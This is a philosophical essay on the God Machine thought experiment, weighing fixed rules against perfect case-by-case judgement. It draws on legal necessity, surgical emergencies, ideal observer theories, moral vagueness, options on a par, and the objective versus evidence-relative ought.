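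Blackstone gives an example of judges extending a law whose wording was too narrow. The law forbade laymen to lay hands on a priest, and the judges held that it also applied to someone who hurt a priest with a weapon.

Schauer also claims, more surprisingly, that a rule must sometimes give the wrong result to be a rule at all. Suppose the restaurant owner admits every dog that won't annoy anybody and turns away every customer who will. The sign on her door then makes no difference, because she is applying the rule's purpose directly. To follow the rule, she has to turn away at least some quiet dogs. Schauer thinks this can be worthwhile when the people at the door are bad at predicting which dogs will bark. He also lets people override a rule when following it would be bad enough, so the judges in Bologna could spare the surgeon without abandoning the law.

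### How the law makes room for emergencies

Pufendorf's *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* has a chapter on necessity, which covers the power it gives people over themselves and over others. Harris's two examples divide the same way. Many legal systems now have a general defence of necessity for people who break the law to prevent something worse. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen set out an influential version with three conditions. The act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than is reasonably necessary, and the harm it does must not be disproportionate to the harm it avoids.

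Surgery without consent has its own body of law. In *Re F*, reported in 1990, the House of Lords considered whether doctors could sterilise a 36-year-old woman with a severe mental disability. She could not consent, and nobody else had the power to consent for her. The judges held that doctors may treat such a patient if the treatment is in her best interests. Many people would now find the sterilisation disturbing, but Lord Goff's explanation of the principle also covers ordinary emergencies. He imagined a surgeon amputating a limb to free an unconscious passenger trapped in the wreckage after a railway accident.

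Lord Goff's principle protects a rescuer only if he cannot practicably communicate with the patient and does what a reasonable person would do in the patient's best interests. It does not protect somebody who intervenes against the patient's known wishes, or when a more appropriate person is available and willing to help. These conditions cover much of the context of the roadside operation, including whether an ambulance is near. They also depend on what people know. If the passenger decided years ago to refuse all operations but the motorist does not know this, the refusal is not one of the passenger's "known wishes".

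Licensing laws need an exception as well, because an amateur who opens a windpipe appears to be practising medicine. California's law on medical practice, for instance, does not prohibit service in an emergency. Without such an exception, Ramírez Pérez's neighbours could have broken the law by helping her, depending on where they lived.

All these exceptions rely on words like "emergency", "reasonable" and "best interests", which do not specify which facts count. Somebody still has to decide whether a blocked windpipe with an ambulance four minutes away is an emergency. The law therefore combines fairly blunt rules with a good deal of judgement.

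Courts also usually exercise that judgement after the event. By the time the judges in Bologna finished what Blackstone calls a long debate, the patient had either recovered or died. A wrong decision would have been a disaster for the surgeon, but it could not have stopped him from treating the patient. The God Machine intervenes before the act, so if it misapplies a rule, the patient gets no treatment.

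### The black list, the white list and the assembly

Harris asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu replied in 2016 that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly. Some types of action would be on the borderline between those that the machine should prevent and those that it should permit, and the assembly would decide about these. Other types would be on a black list or a white list irrevocably. If members of the assembly were about to move one of these, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but they point out that democracy brought Hitler to power. (He was appointed by a president after his party had won the most seats without a majority, but the point that voters can choose terribly stands.)

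Persson and Savulescu's example for the black list is killing and torturing "innocent and non-consenting people". They give no example for the white list. The wording already includes some context, since innocence depends on what a person has done and consent on what he thinks. It would not ban killing a murderous attacker in self-defence, or helping a dying patient to die at his own request. They do not discuss the surgery cases in this reply, but their wording can be tested on the six pairs of cases that differ in one fact.

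The result depends on whether "killing" means any act that causes death or acting with the aim of causing death.

| What differs between the two cases | If killing means aiming at death | If killing means causing death |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the airway is blocked | The wording allows both cuts. | It separates them only if the needless cut is fatal and the necessary one is not. |
| Whether labour is obstructed | It allows both operations. | It separates them only if the needless operation alone kills the baby, and a baby about to be born counts as a person. |
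| How near help is | It allows both cuts. | It treats both alike if the cut has the same result, wherever the ambulance is. |
| Whether a conscious patient consents | It allows both operations. | It separates them only if the operation is fatal. |
| Whether presumed consent is correct | It allows both operations. | It separates them only if the operation is fatal and "non-consenting" means having refused. |
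| What the agent intends | It allows the rescue and stops the attempt to kill. | It treats both alike if the cut has the same result. |

If killing means aiming at death, the black list distinguishes a rescuer from a murderer, the distinction Persson and Savulescu care about most. But it does not protect a passenger whose windpipe is clear from a well-meaning motorist who is about to cut into his neck. If killing means causing death, the list stops some of these mistakes, but it also stops a motorist whose cut is the passenger's best chance but would fail. Like the law of Bologna, it then ignores why the motorist is cutting.

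"Non-consenting" is ambiguous too. An unconscious passenger has not consented, but he may not have refused. If the word covers everyone who has not actually consented, it applies both to a passenger who would welcome the operation and to one who decided against it years ago.

The assembly could try a more detailed entry, such as "cutting another person, unless the cut is needed to save his life, nobody better qualified can arrive in time, and he would not refuse it". This deals with most of the pairs in which one person operates on another. But a machine that only reads minds may be unable to determine whether the cut is needed, and "needed" doesn't specify how much the cut must improve the passenger's chances. Whether a longer entry could remove every such gap is again the question of codifiability, and an assembly might reasonably settle for an entry that nearly always works.

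A bigger problem is that entries on the black list are permanent. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, whom it called Jodie and Mary. Mary depended on Jodie's heart, and doctors expected both to die within months if they stayed together. Jodie survived the separation, which, as expected, killed Mary almost at once. In allowing the surgery, Lord Justice Brooke, one of the judges, relied on necessity and on Stephen's three conditions.

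Mary was innocent and could not consent. Some people think the operation was a wrongful killing, and her parents opposed it, so a machine that stopped it would not have been obviously mistaken. But if killing includes causing a death that one knows will follow, Persson and Savulescu's wording would have ruled out the operation before the twins were born. The assembly could not have made an exception afterwards, because the machine would have changed the members' minds without their noticing. In Pufendorf's version of the Bologna story, the statute banned interpretation, but the judges were still free to ignore that ban.

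Persson and Savulescu suggest that in borderline cases, the reason to prevent a type of act that the machine at first permits grows stronger if people commit it often. This makes sense for acts that each do a little harm, because the harm adds up, but not for roadside operations that save lives. If people performed a thousand successful operations a year instead of ten, the reason to prevent them would be weaker.

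### A thousand cuttings in the street

Following an imperfect rule can still be better than judging each case separately. Suppose that people cut somebody in the street 1,000 times in a year, and that 990 of these acts are attacks and 10 are rescues (the figures are invented). A controller that enforces a flat ban makes 10 mistakes, because it also stops the rescues. A controller that judges each case makes 20 mistakes if it is right 98 per cent of the time, and none if it is always right.

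Rescues are so rare that the ban gives the right result 99 per cent of the time, without anyone examining the case. If all mistakes are equally bad, a judge that is right 98 per cent of the time does worse than the ban, and judging is worthwhile only if the judge is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

They may not be equally bad, however. Let missing an attack cost 1 and blocking a rescue cost *k*. The ban blocks all 10 rescues, so it costs 10*k*. If the judge is equally reliable with attacks and rescues, it misses 2 per cent of the 990 attacks and blocks 2 per cent of the 10 rescues. On average this costs

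0.02 × 990 + 0.02 × 10*k* = 19.8 + 0.2*k*.

| Cost of blocking a rescue (*k*) | Cost of the ban | Cost of the 98 per cent judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 50 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 21.8 |

The two costs are equal when *k* is about 2.02. If blocking a rescue is more than about twice as bad as missing an attack, the fallible judge is the better choice, although it makes twice as many mistakes. More generally, a judge that is wrong in a proportion *e* of both kinds of case does better than the ban if

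*e* < *k* / (99 + *k*).

If *k* is 5, for example, the judge needs to be right only a little more than 95 per cent of the time.

The size of *k* depends on how harmful the attacks are and how often the rescues work, since blocking a rescue and missing an attack can both lead to a death. If half of the attacks would be fatal and an amateur's operation saves a life only one time in five, then counting only deaths, *k* is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4, and the ban is far better. If most attacks cause minor cuts and most rescuers are surgeons, *k* could easily be above 5.

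The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A judge that blocked all 10 rescues and missed 10 attacks would be right 98 per cent of the time, but worse than the ban however large *k* was. Such a judge is quite possible, because anyone who sees 99 attacks for every rescue may stop expecting rescues.

Writing a better rule is often an alternative to finding a better judge. Suppose nine of the ten rescuers are surgeons and surgeons never attack anyone. A ban with an exception for surgeons then makes only one mistake, and it does better than the 98 per cent judge until blocking a rescue is about 25 times as bad as missing an attack. The one person it wrongly stops is the amateur in Harris's example. The example is therefore a good objection to the claim that the rule is always right, but a much weaker one to using it.

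### What a perfect judge would still need rules for

The perfect judge makes fewer mistakes than any rule except one that also makes none. Rules still have a point, since people have reasons for them besides avoiding mistakes.

Hearing a case properly takes human judges days or months, so it is often sensible for them to apply a rough rule quickly. Savulescu and Persson's computer works so fast that it would gain almost nothing from doing so. Blackstone's fear that there would be as many rules as minds does not apply either, because there is only one judge. A perfect judge would also treat like cases alike, since supervenience guarantees that they deserve the same verdict.

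Predictability still matters under the God Machine, though less than under ordinary law. People want to know what the law forbids so that they can avoid punishment, but the God Machine only changes people's minds and does not punish them. They might still want to make plans that depend on its decisions. A surgeon who develops a risky new operation would like to know whether the machine will let her perform it, and if the answer depends on a difficult moral question, she may be unable to work it out. She could learn the answer from a published rule, or from a perfect judge that announced its verdicts in advance, but the machine in the story works in secret.

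People would still need rules to coordinate with one another, even if the judge would not. Drivers have to keep to the same side of the road, but it hardly matters which. Neither side is the right one until there is a convention, so even an omniscient judge could not identify it beforehand. Once drivers have a convention, breaking it can be gravely wrong. Rescuers need conventions too. If three passers-by each assume that someone else has called an ambulance, the passenger may die even though all three meant well. A perfect judge would treat such conventions as facts about the situation, but it could not replace them unless it told people what to do, which the God Machine does not do.

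Rules also let people check the machine. The assembly could find out whether it had obeyed a rule such as "never stop a surgeon from operating on an unconscious patient in danger of death". Finding out whether it had judged a thousand cases correctly would be much harder, because the assembly would know less about each case than the machine did. Checking a perfect machine would be a waste of time, but people would need some evidence that it was perfect before they gave up the rule. Plato's patients have the same difficulty if they cannot tell the doctor from the impostor.

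Knowing every fact would not be enough to rid a controller of error and bias. It could still care less about poor passengers than about rich ones, and then a rule against considering their wealth would improve its decisions. It could also know everything about Jodie and Mary and be as unsure as anybody else whether the surgeons should operate.

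## Whether all the facts would settle the verdict

Two people can agree about everything that happened to Jodie and Mary, the conjoined twins, and still disagree about whether the surgeons should have separated them. There is nevertheless a tempting argument that a controller with all the facts could never be in doubt about such a case:

1. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect.
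2. A fact-knowing controller knows every non-moral respect in which any two acts differ.
3. So whenever two acts differ morally, the controller can tell them apart.
4. So the controller knows which acts are wrong.

The argument fails at its last step, because a controller can sort acts perfectly by the facts about them and still not know which are wrong. Similarly, someone could sort foreign coins perfectly by size, metal and design without knowing which were worth most.

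Supervenience implies that some function *f* leads from the complete non-moral description of an act to its moral status, so that

*M(a)* = *f(N(a))*.

But supervenience doesn't determine which function from facts to verdicts is correct. The six pairs of operations that differ in one fact make twelve cases. If each is either permissible or wrong, there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways of marking them. All of these are consistent with supervenience, because no two cases are exactly alike. In one of them, the motorist who opens a blocked windpipe acts wrongly and the one who cuts to kill acts permissibly.

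Supervenience lets a controller apply its verdict on one act to an exact duplicate. This helps little in practice because no two roadside operations are exactly alike. The controller therefore needs a moral standard as well as the facts.

### Where the standard could come from

In Savulescu and Persson's story, the standard comes from an advanced science of morality. Harris objects in *How Narrow the Strait!* that what makes killing immoral is not a scientific question. A pathologist can establish that a man bled to death from a cut in his throat, and a psychologist may be able to establish that the person holding the knife wanted him to die, but neither has a test for whether the killing was wrong.

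Harris is probably right that moral philosophy is not an experimental science, but neither is number theory, and computers are good at that. His point shows that the machine's builders would need some moral philosophy, but it doesn't show that they would find no answers in it.

In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young defines gross immorality by majority agreement. Under this definition the facts would settle the verdict, because what most people think is a non-moral fact. If the share of people who regarded an act as grossly immoral rose from 49 to 51 per cent, the act would become grossly immoral. Supervenience would still hold, since the facts would have changed too. Young means the definition to cover thoughts as well as behaviour, so a majority could also make a daydream grossly immoral.

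Majorities have approved of slavery, as we have seen, and they can also contradict themselves. Take the American who stabbed his partner at her request to end her pregnancy at 24 weeks. Leave aside the danger to the woman, and suppose that a society has three members with these opinions:

| Member | Is a fetus at 24 weeks a person? | Is killing a person grossly immoral even at the mother's request? | Did the man do something grossly immoral? |
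|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bernard | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. The controller would condemn the man if it counted votes on principles, but not if it counted votes on his act. Young's definition suggests counting votes on the act. But if the assembly then asked why the controller had let him go ahead, the controller could not give a reason that most people accepted.

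The philosopher David DeGrazia has a more selective proposal. Since citizens disagree about abortion, the death penalty and much else, he suggests that a state count something as a moral improvement only if all reasonable moral views agree that it is one. He thinks the criminal law already does something like this when it punishes murder, theft and rape but not a failure to give to charity. He holds that the views of socialists, libertarians and moral conservatives can all be reasonable, but those of neo-Nazis and defenders of apartheid are not.

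This suits the God Machine quite well, since it deals only with the gravest wrongs. It would stop a slave trader whatever the majority thought. But DeGrazia admits that it is very hard to explain what "reasonable" means without begging the question. He requires a reasonable view to grant people some sort of moral equality. That is a good requirement, but it is a moral one, so the controller could not derive it from the non-moral facts.

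His proposal also offers little help when reasonable views conflict, as they did over the twins. A machine that stopped only what every reasonable view condemns would have let the surgeons decide whether to operate.

### Judges without ignorance or bias

Another way to close the gap is to define right and wrong by the reactions of an imaginary judge. An ideal observer has all the non-moral facts and no bias, and the theory is that an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. A summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, traces versions of the theory to David Hume and Adam Smith. Roderick Firth worked out the best-known modern version in 1952, and he gave his observer six qualities:

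- Omniscience about non-moral facts. The observer knows whether the windpipe is blocked and where the ambulance is. Firth left out moral facts to avoid a circle, since the theory would otherwise explain what is right by the approval of someone who approves because he already knows what is right.
- Omnipercipience, which is the power to imagine all these facts vividly. Anyone can know that a caesarean without an anaesthetic hurts, but this observer imagines the pain as fully as the mother's relief when the baby cries.
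- Disinterestedness. The observer has no special interest in any particular person, so the passenger's father would not qualify.
- Dispassionateness. No anger, jealousy or affection towards particular people affects the observer's reactions.
- Consistency. The observer reacts in the same way whenever it considers the same act.
- Normality in all other respects. The observer is otherwise like an ordinary human being.

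A controller that knows all the facts has the knowledge by definition, but it may lack the other five qualities. The God Machine, for example, isn't a normal human being. This may not matter, because it could work out how a normal person with those qualities would react, just as somebody who dislikes opera can predict which singer the audience will applaud.

A common objection to ideal observer theory is that nobody can imagine knowing everything, so nobody can tell what an ideal observer would think. This is a serious problem for anyone using the theory in an emergency. A controller that knows all the non-moral facts is much better placed to use it.

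R. M. Hare imagined a similar judge in *Moral Thinking* (1981). His archangel knows everything relevant, reasons without mistakes and doesn't favor himself or his friends. He can see at once what to do in a new situation, so he doesn't need the rough principles that people depend on.

Firth relies on what an observer would feel, whereas Hare relies on what moral words mean. Hare holds that if you say someone ought to do something, you are prescribing it for every situation of the same kind, including those in which it would be done to you. In one of his examples, a driver wants to move somebody's bicycle so that he can park his car. The driver has to imagine being the cyclist, with the cyclist's wishes. Hare thinks that if he does this fully, he will acquire a wish as strong as the cyclist's about what should happen to him in that position. If the cyclist minds only slightly and the driver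 badly wants the space, the driver may move the bicycle.

This becomes a form of utilitarianism when extended to everyone an act affects. If Hare is right, all archangels reach the same verdict because they apply the same logic to the same facts, and a controller that knows all the facts needs only the ability to think. This would answer Harris's suspicion that even godlike powers of thought might not be enough.

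Many philosophers doubt that so much can follow from the meaning of "ought". A transplant surgeon may understand exactly how much five dying patients want to live, and still think he ought not to kill a healthy visitor for her organs. He doesn't seem to be misusing the word. Hare would say that surgeons should have a firm rule against such killings, because they are not archangels and would often misjudge the results. That reason doesn't apply to an archangel, so a controller built on Hare's model would presumably let some of these killings go ahead, and most people would regard it as broken.

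The caesarean raises a different problem for Hare, because a baby about to be born has few preferences and none about growing up. Hare argued elsewhere that we should do to others what we are glad people did to us, and most of us are glad that nobody let us die before birth. The archangel would therefore consider the preferences the child will have if he lives. It is not obvious that these should count as much as the preferences of a woman who already exists, and more facts about the child would not make this clearer.

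### Two observers and one caesarean

On Firth's theory, an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. Richard Brandt and, later, Thomas Carson objected that two ideal observers might disagree. Normal people differ in how much they care about various things, and knowledge and impartiality may not remove all these differences.

Suppose that Ramírez Pérez and her baby had the following chances of survival (the figures are invented).

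| | If she waits | If she operates | Effect of operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 90 per cent | 60 per cent | down 30 points |
| Baby | 10 per cent | 60 per cent | up 50 points |

Two ideal observers, Anna and Ben, know these chances, imagine the pain and the possible grief vividly, and favour nobody. Anna gives the two lives equal weight. Ben gives the mother's life twice the weight of the baby's, because she has plans and attachments and her other children need her. If *w* is the weight of the mother's life relative to the baby's, operating is better overall when

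50 > 30*w*, or *w* < 1.67.

Anna's *w* is 1, so she approves of the operation. Ben's is 2, so he does not.

Ben may still think a woman is entitled to take a greater risk with her own life than he would recommend, in which case neither observer would want the God Machine to stop her. The disagreement is more serious if she is unconscious and a neighbour picks up the knife. Suppose she has never considered whose life should come first. Ben may now think the neighbour is committing a grave wrong by gambling with the mother's life for the sake of the child, while Anna may think he is doing his duty. A controller would stop the neighbour if it followed Ben's judgment but not if it followed Anna's.

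Firth could insist that Anna or Ben must have some hidden fault, but then he would have to say what it is. Brandt looked for such disagreements among real people. During fieldwork with the Hopi of Arizona, he reported that children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds died, and that adults did not object. He looked for a belief that would explain the adults' attitude, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none. His evidence makes it more plausible that some moral disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. He may have missed a relevant belief, though, and neither the Hopi nor the Americans who disapproved were all-knowing or free from bias.

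If ideal observers can disagree, Firth's definition has the odd result that the neighbour's act is neither right nor wrong, which is not what either observer thinks. The act isn't right, since Ben would not approve of it, and it isn't wrong, since Anna would not disapprove of it.

### Whether Anna or Ben is mistaken

Moral realists believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes. They will normally say that either Anna or Ben is mistaken, however well informed both are. But they disagree about what a fact-knowing controller would know. Some identify moral facts with natural ones. On their view, the controller knows the fact that makes the neighbour's act wrong but might not recognise it as wrongness, just as somebody can know Samuel Clemens without realising that he is Mark Twain. Others think that moral facts are additional to natural ones, so the controller could know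 every natural fact about the neighbour's act without knowing that it is wrong. On either view, a fully omniscient controller would know that the act is wrong.

Relativists think that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a standard, such as that of a society. Anna might be right by the village's standards, and Ben by those of the hospital eight hours away. A fact-knowing controller could know both standards and what each implies. On this view, even a fully omniscient controller would find no further truth about which standard was correct, so it would have to judge by one without being able to show that the other was mistaken.

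Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude such as disapproval, rather than describing the act. On this view, a controller could know everything there is to know about the neighbour and still not have reached a verdict, because a verdict would require an attitude towards him. Many expressivists accept talk of moral truth, but they think that "it is true that he acted wrongly" adds little to "he acted wrongly", so anyone who says it is also expressing an attitude.

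Error theorists believe that no moral claim is true. If they are right, a fully omniscient controller would know that nothing is grossly immoral, so the God Machine would never intervene if it followed its instructions.

Harris's suggestion that perhaps not even God could judge such acts therefore fits badly with forms of moral realism on which every moral question has an answer. It fits better with views on which there may be nothing more to know. A realist can also agree with Harris about some cases if the moral facts can be incomplete, leaving some moral questions without an answer.

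### How likely must the rescue be to succeed?

Suppose that the passenger has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if the motorist waits for the ambulance. If cutting would raise this to 51 per cent, most people would tell the motorist to put the penknife away, because it seems reckless for an amateur to cut a stranger's throat for one percentage point. If cutting would raise it to 99 per cent, he may surely go ahead. Now imagine a row of 481 motorists, the first with a 51 per cent chance of success and each of the others with a chance a tenth of a point higher than the one before. The following argument then seems to forbid all of them to cut:

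1. The motorist at 51 per cent may not cut.
2. If a motorist may not cut, neither may the next one in the row.
3. So the motorist at 99 per cent may not cut.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. Each of the 480 steps looks harmless, but the conclusion is absurd. If we reject the second premise, however, we seem to be saying that there are two neighbouring motorists, at 73.4 and 73.5 per cent perhaps, of whom only one may cut. (A controller that foresaw the result of each operation would not need the chances, but it could face the same puzzle about how many extra months of life would justify the cut.)

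Such puzzles arise about more than chances of survival. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, imagines a father watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is hard to believe that 31 seconds is too long if 30 is not. She also suggests that you may not cut off one person's arm to save one life, but may do so to save a billion. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, asks whether there is a particular millisecond at which a human embryo growing in an artificial incubator acquires a higher moral status than a cat.

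Timothy Williamson argues that in puzzles of this kind there is an exact boundary, but we cannot know where it is. His view is called epistemicism because it treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance. Suppose a man is bald if he has fewer than 3,832 hairs on his head. You might guess this number correctly, but you would not know it, because the boundary depends on how everybody uses the word "bald". If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere and you would probably have made the same guess. On this view, a fully omniscient controller would know the boundary and apply it to the 481 motorists.

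The opposing view is that there is no boundary to know. In an early statement of this view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1902 that some uncertainty comes from the speaker's indeterminate habits of language, not from ignorance. If nobody has ever decided exactly what "bald" means, even God could not find out whether a borderline man is bald.

Schoenfield argues that neither explanation suits morality if moral realism is true. She describes a couple who agonise over whether they may end a pregnancy at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist gives them data about how people in their community use the word "permissible", and they conclude from it, with relief, that the abortion is permissible. Nobody would mind using such data to settle whether an apple is red or orange, as in her example of Kidd's Orange Red. But how people talk seems to be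 the wrong sort of evidence about whether to end a pregnancy, at least if moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks.

The same objection applies to Williamson's account, because he explains our ignorance by saying that the boundary moves when people speak slightly differently. A realist who thinks that the motorist's permission to cut doesn't depend on how people use words needs another explanation of why nobody can find the boundary. She might say that moral judgement is too coarse to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, just as a bathroom scale can't weigh a stamp. That may be true, but it makes the puzzle look like ordinary ignorance, and epistemicists need to explain what is special about vagueness.

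Schoenfield also considers the possibility that "permissible" keeps its meaning however people use it, because it refers to an especially important property in the world. If there is one such property and it has a precise boundary, "permissible" is not vague. If several precise properties are equally good candidates and people's usage can't narrow them down, she argues, the vagueness is in the world and not just in the language. She concludes that realists who accept moral vagueness should regard it as ontic, meaning it would remain even among omniscient beings who spoke a perfect language. On her view, an omniscient controller would know everything about the motorists and still find no exact point at which cutting becomes permissible.

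She argues by eliminating alternatives, so her argument could fail if she has missed one, and she does not claim to have covered them all. She also accepts that some readers will find vagueness in the world so strange that they would rather give up moral realism or deny that morality is vague. Others have defended the alternatives. *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) objects that the story of the anthropologist assumes that linguistic data can settle an indeterminate moral question. Wen offers a language-based account meant for a minimal kind of realist. In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne (2022) argues that several recent objections to hidden moral boundaries fail.

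### What an omniscient speaker would say

Philosophers used omniscient beings to test theories of vagueness well before the God Machine. *God's silence* (Paganini 2010) describes a row of women whose heights fall by tiny steps from two metres to one metre. Somebody asks God of each woman in turn, "Is this woman tall?" Williamson argued that God, if he were cooperative and used his discretion conservatively, would stop saying yes at a particular woman. Any other omniscient being who followed the same policy would stop at the same woman, which suggests that there is a boundary between tall and not tall.

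Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, examined the question using supervaluationism, the theory that we could make a vague word precise in many equally acceptable ways. Suppose we could acceptably put the boundary for the motorists anywhere between 65 and 85 per cent. It is then definitely true that a motorist at 90 per cent may cut, because he may do so wherever we put the boundary. It is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a motorist at 75 per cent may cut. Paganini reports that Hawthorne defines an omniscient being as one who believes all and only what is definitely true, and whose beliefs are all knowledge. Such a being believes neither that the motorist at 75 per cent may cut nor that he may not, and is still omniscient.

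According to Paganini, Hawthorne thinks that a cooperative God would give a clear yes about the tallest women, and that his answer would then gradually change into something that was definitely not a yes. Paganini objects that this would not be cooperative. If a woman is definitely a borderline case, God knows it and should say so. But the first woman he called borderline would mark another sharp boundary. To avoid that, there must be borderline cases of borderline cases, and so on, until God reaches a woman about whose height nothing definite is true at any level. Paganini concludes that God cannot cooperate in the experiment, so it cannot test the theory. Staying silent would not obviously help, since God's first silence would also mark a boundary.

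Unlike God in this experiment, a controller cannot trail off, because it must either stop each motorist or let him cut. As it goes along the row of 481, it must reach a first motorist whom it lets cut, so its conduct will have a sharp boundary even if morality does not.

If Williamson is right that there is a hidden boundary, a controller that drew its line a tenth of a point away from it would treat one motorist wrongly. If there is no such boundary, a line anywhere in the middle region is acceptable, just as eighteen is not a mistaken voting age because eighteen and a month would have done as well. The controller could instead use a lottery that stopped a smaller share of motorists as their chances improved, but then it might stop one motorist and allow another in exactly the same situation.

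### Two options on a par

Vagueness is not the only reason why a moral question might lack the kind of answer that people expect. Go back to Anna and Ben, and suppose that neither is mistaken because no exact weight for the mother's life is correct. Any *w* between 1 and 2 is acceptable. Operating raises the baby's chance by 50 points and lowers the mother's by 30, so its overall effect is

50 − 30*w*,

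which is +20 if *w* is 1 and −10 if *w* is 2. Neither option is better on every acceptable weight.

Operating and waiting are not equally good. If they were, a slight improvement to either would make it the better option. Suppose that a cleaner knife raises the baby's chance by one more point. The overall effect of operating now runs from +21 to −9, depending on the weight used, so operating is still not better on every acceptable weight. It would be better on all of them only if the baby's gain exceeded 60 points, and waiting would be only if the gain fell below 30. Between those limits, small improvements to either option don't change the comparison.

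Ruth Chang calls options like these "on a par". In "Hard Choices" (2017, abstract on PhilArchive), she argues that in the most typical hard choices, we can compare the options, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She thinks this, rather than ignorance, makes the choices hard. The model with a range of weights only roughly captures her idea, because it also fits rival accounts. John Broome, for example, treats such cases as vague, so that it is indeterminate which option is better.

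The difference affects what an omniscient controller would know. If Chang is right, it would know that operating and waiting are on a par, which answers the question of how they compare. If Broome is right, it would know only that it is indeterminate which is better.

On Chang's view, the God Machine's decision would also be easy. If the options are on a par, Ramírez Pérez does nothing gravely wrong by choosing either, so the machine should leave her alone. Chang has also suggested that an agent can give herself a reason to prefer one of two such options by committing to it. A woman who resolves not to lose another baby may then have most reason to operate. A controller could not make that resolution for her, though it could know about it.

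### Acting when there is no answer

If there is no truth about whether the motorist at 75 per cent may cut, an omniscient being is not missing any knowledge when it has no answer. "Perhaps not even God" would then be correct about this motorist, but neither the motorist himself nor any surgeon, judge or bystander could do better. This gives Harris no reason to prefer human judgement to the controller's.

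The controller still has to either intervene or let the motorist cut. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams distinguishes agents who cannot find out what they ought to do from agents for whom there is no determinate answer, and asks what guidance a moral theory can offer the second group. A person who is merely ignorant can look for more evidence or ask somebody wiser, but an omniscient controller cannot, so it would need a policy for cases where the answer is indeterminate.

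Savulescu and Persson's principle that only preventing something worse can justify interfering with freedom suggests that the machine should leave the motorist alone at 75 per cent. It is not definitely true that he is about to do something wrong, let alone gravely wrong, so the machine has no clear justification for interfering.

The machine therefore has to distinguish grave wrongs from lesser wrongs, rather than wrong acts from permissible ones. This boundary is just as vague, since Savulescu and Persson don't say how much damage a grave wrong has to do. A sadist who bruises his victim is presumably below the threshold and one who blinds him is above it, but no exact injury seems to mark the change. Savulescu and Persson leave borderline types of action to their democratic assembly. If there is a hidden moral boundary, a vote is weak evidence of exactly where it lies. But if there isn't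 one, the assembly can draw the line anywhere in the borderline region, as legislators choose a voting age, and an omniscient controller would have no better line to offer.

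## Mistakes, risk and the step from judging to stopping

Harris imagines a father who attacks a man he believes is raping his daughter. Suppose the father is wrong, and his daughter is an actress rehearsing a scene with a colleague when he lets himself into her flat, hears her scream and picks up a poker. A bystander in a restaurant makes a similar mistake if he takes a knife to the throat of a man who seems to be choking but is having a fit. Both are about to harm an innocent person without wanting to.

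In a world with a working God Machine, the father would always be wrong to think he had interrupted a rape, because Persson and Savulescu describe the machine as preventing rape. A father who remembered this might put the poker down, but few would remember it at that moment. The machine does not prevent choking, so the bystander has no such reason to doubt what he sees.

Philosophers distinguish the objective ought, what an agent should do given all the facts, from the evidence-relative ought, what the agent should do given his evidence. The father objectively ought to leave the man alone, but on his evidence he ought to defend his daughter. A fact-knowing controller knows about the rehearsal and knows that the father has never heard of it, so it has to decide which ought to use in judging whether to stop him.

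### A doctor with three drugs

*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which the two oughts differ. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but will not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot find out which.

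Let a complete cure be worth 100 and John's death 0, and let drug A be worth 90 for certain (the figures are invented). If Jill picks B or C at random, the expected value is

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50,

which is much less than 90. Suppose that B is in fact the cure.

| What Jill prescribes | Value for John | Objective ought | Evidence-relative ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Wrong, because B would have been better | Right, because 90 is more than 50 |
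| B, by a lucky guess | 100 | Right | Wrong, because she gambled with his life |
| C, by an unlucky guess | 0 | Wrong | Wrong, because she gambled with his life |

Nearly everyone thinks that Jill should prescribe A, and most patients would be appalled by a doctor who chose their drug by tossing a coin, even if the drug happened to cure them. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that only the objective ought matters, because Jill knows that A is not the best drug. If she only wanted to reduce her chance of acting objectively wrongly, she would gamble on B, since A is certain to be wrong and B has an even chance of being right.

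Better evidence could change what Jill ought to do. On these figures, B becomes the better choice once she is more than 90 per cent sure that it is the cure. Littlejohn's *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty* gives harsher figures for a similar case: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial one, 0 for no treatment and −100 for death. A random guess then has an expected value of −25, so the doctor would do better to send the patient home untreated than to guess. She would have to be more than 93 per cent sure before she gave up the safe drug. Even that threshold seems too low, because hardly anyone would accept a 7 per cent risk of death to get rid of the last of a rash.

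### Whether a blameless mistake is wrong

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman thinks only one of these oughts can be the one Jill needs. In *Living with Uncertainty*, he changes the case so that drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes B would be, and her evidence points to C. When she asks a very well-informed adviser what to do, he replies that objectively she ought to prescribe A, subjectively B and prospectively C. Jill would be right to complain that he had not answered her, since she can give John only one drug and wants to know which.

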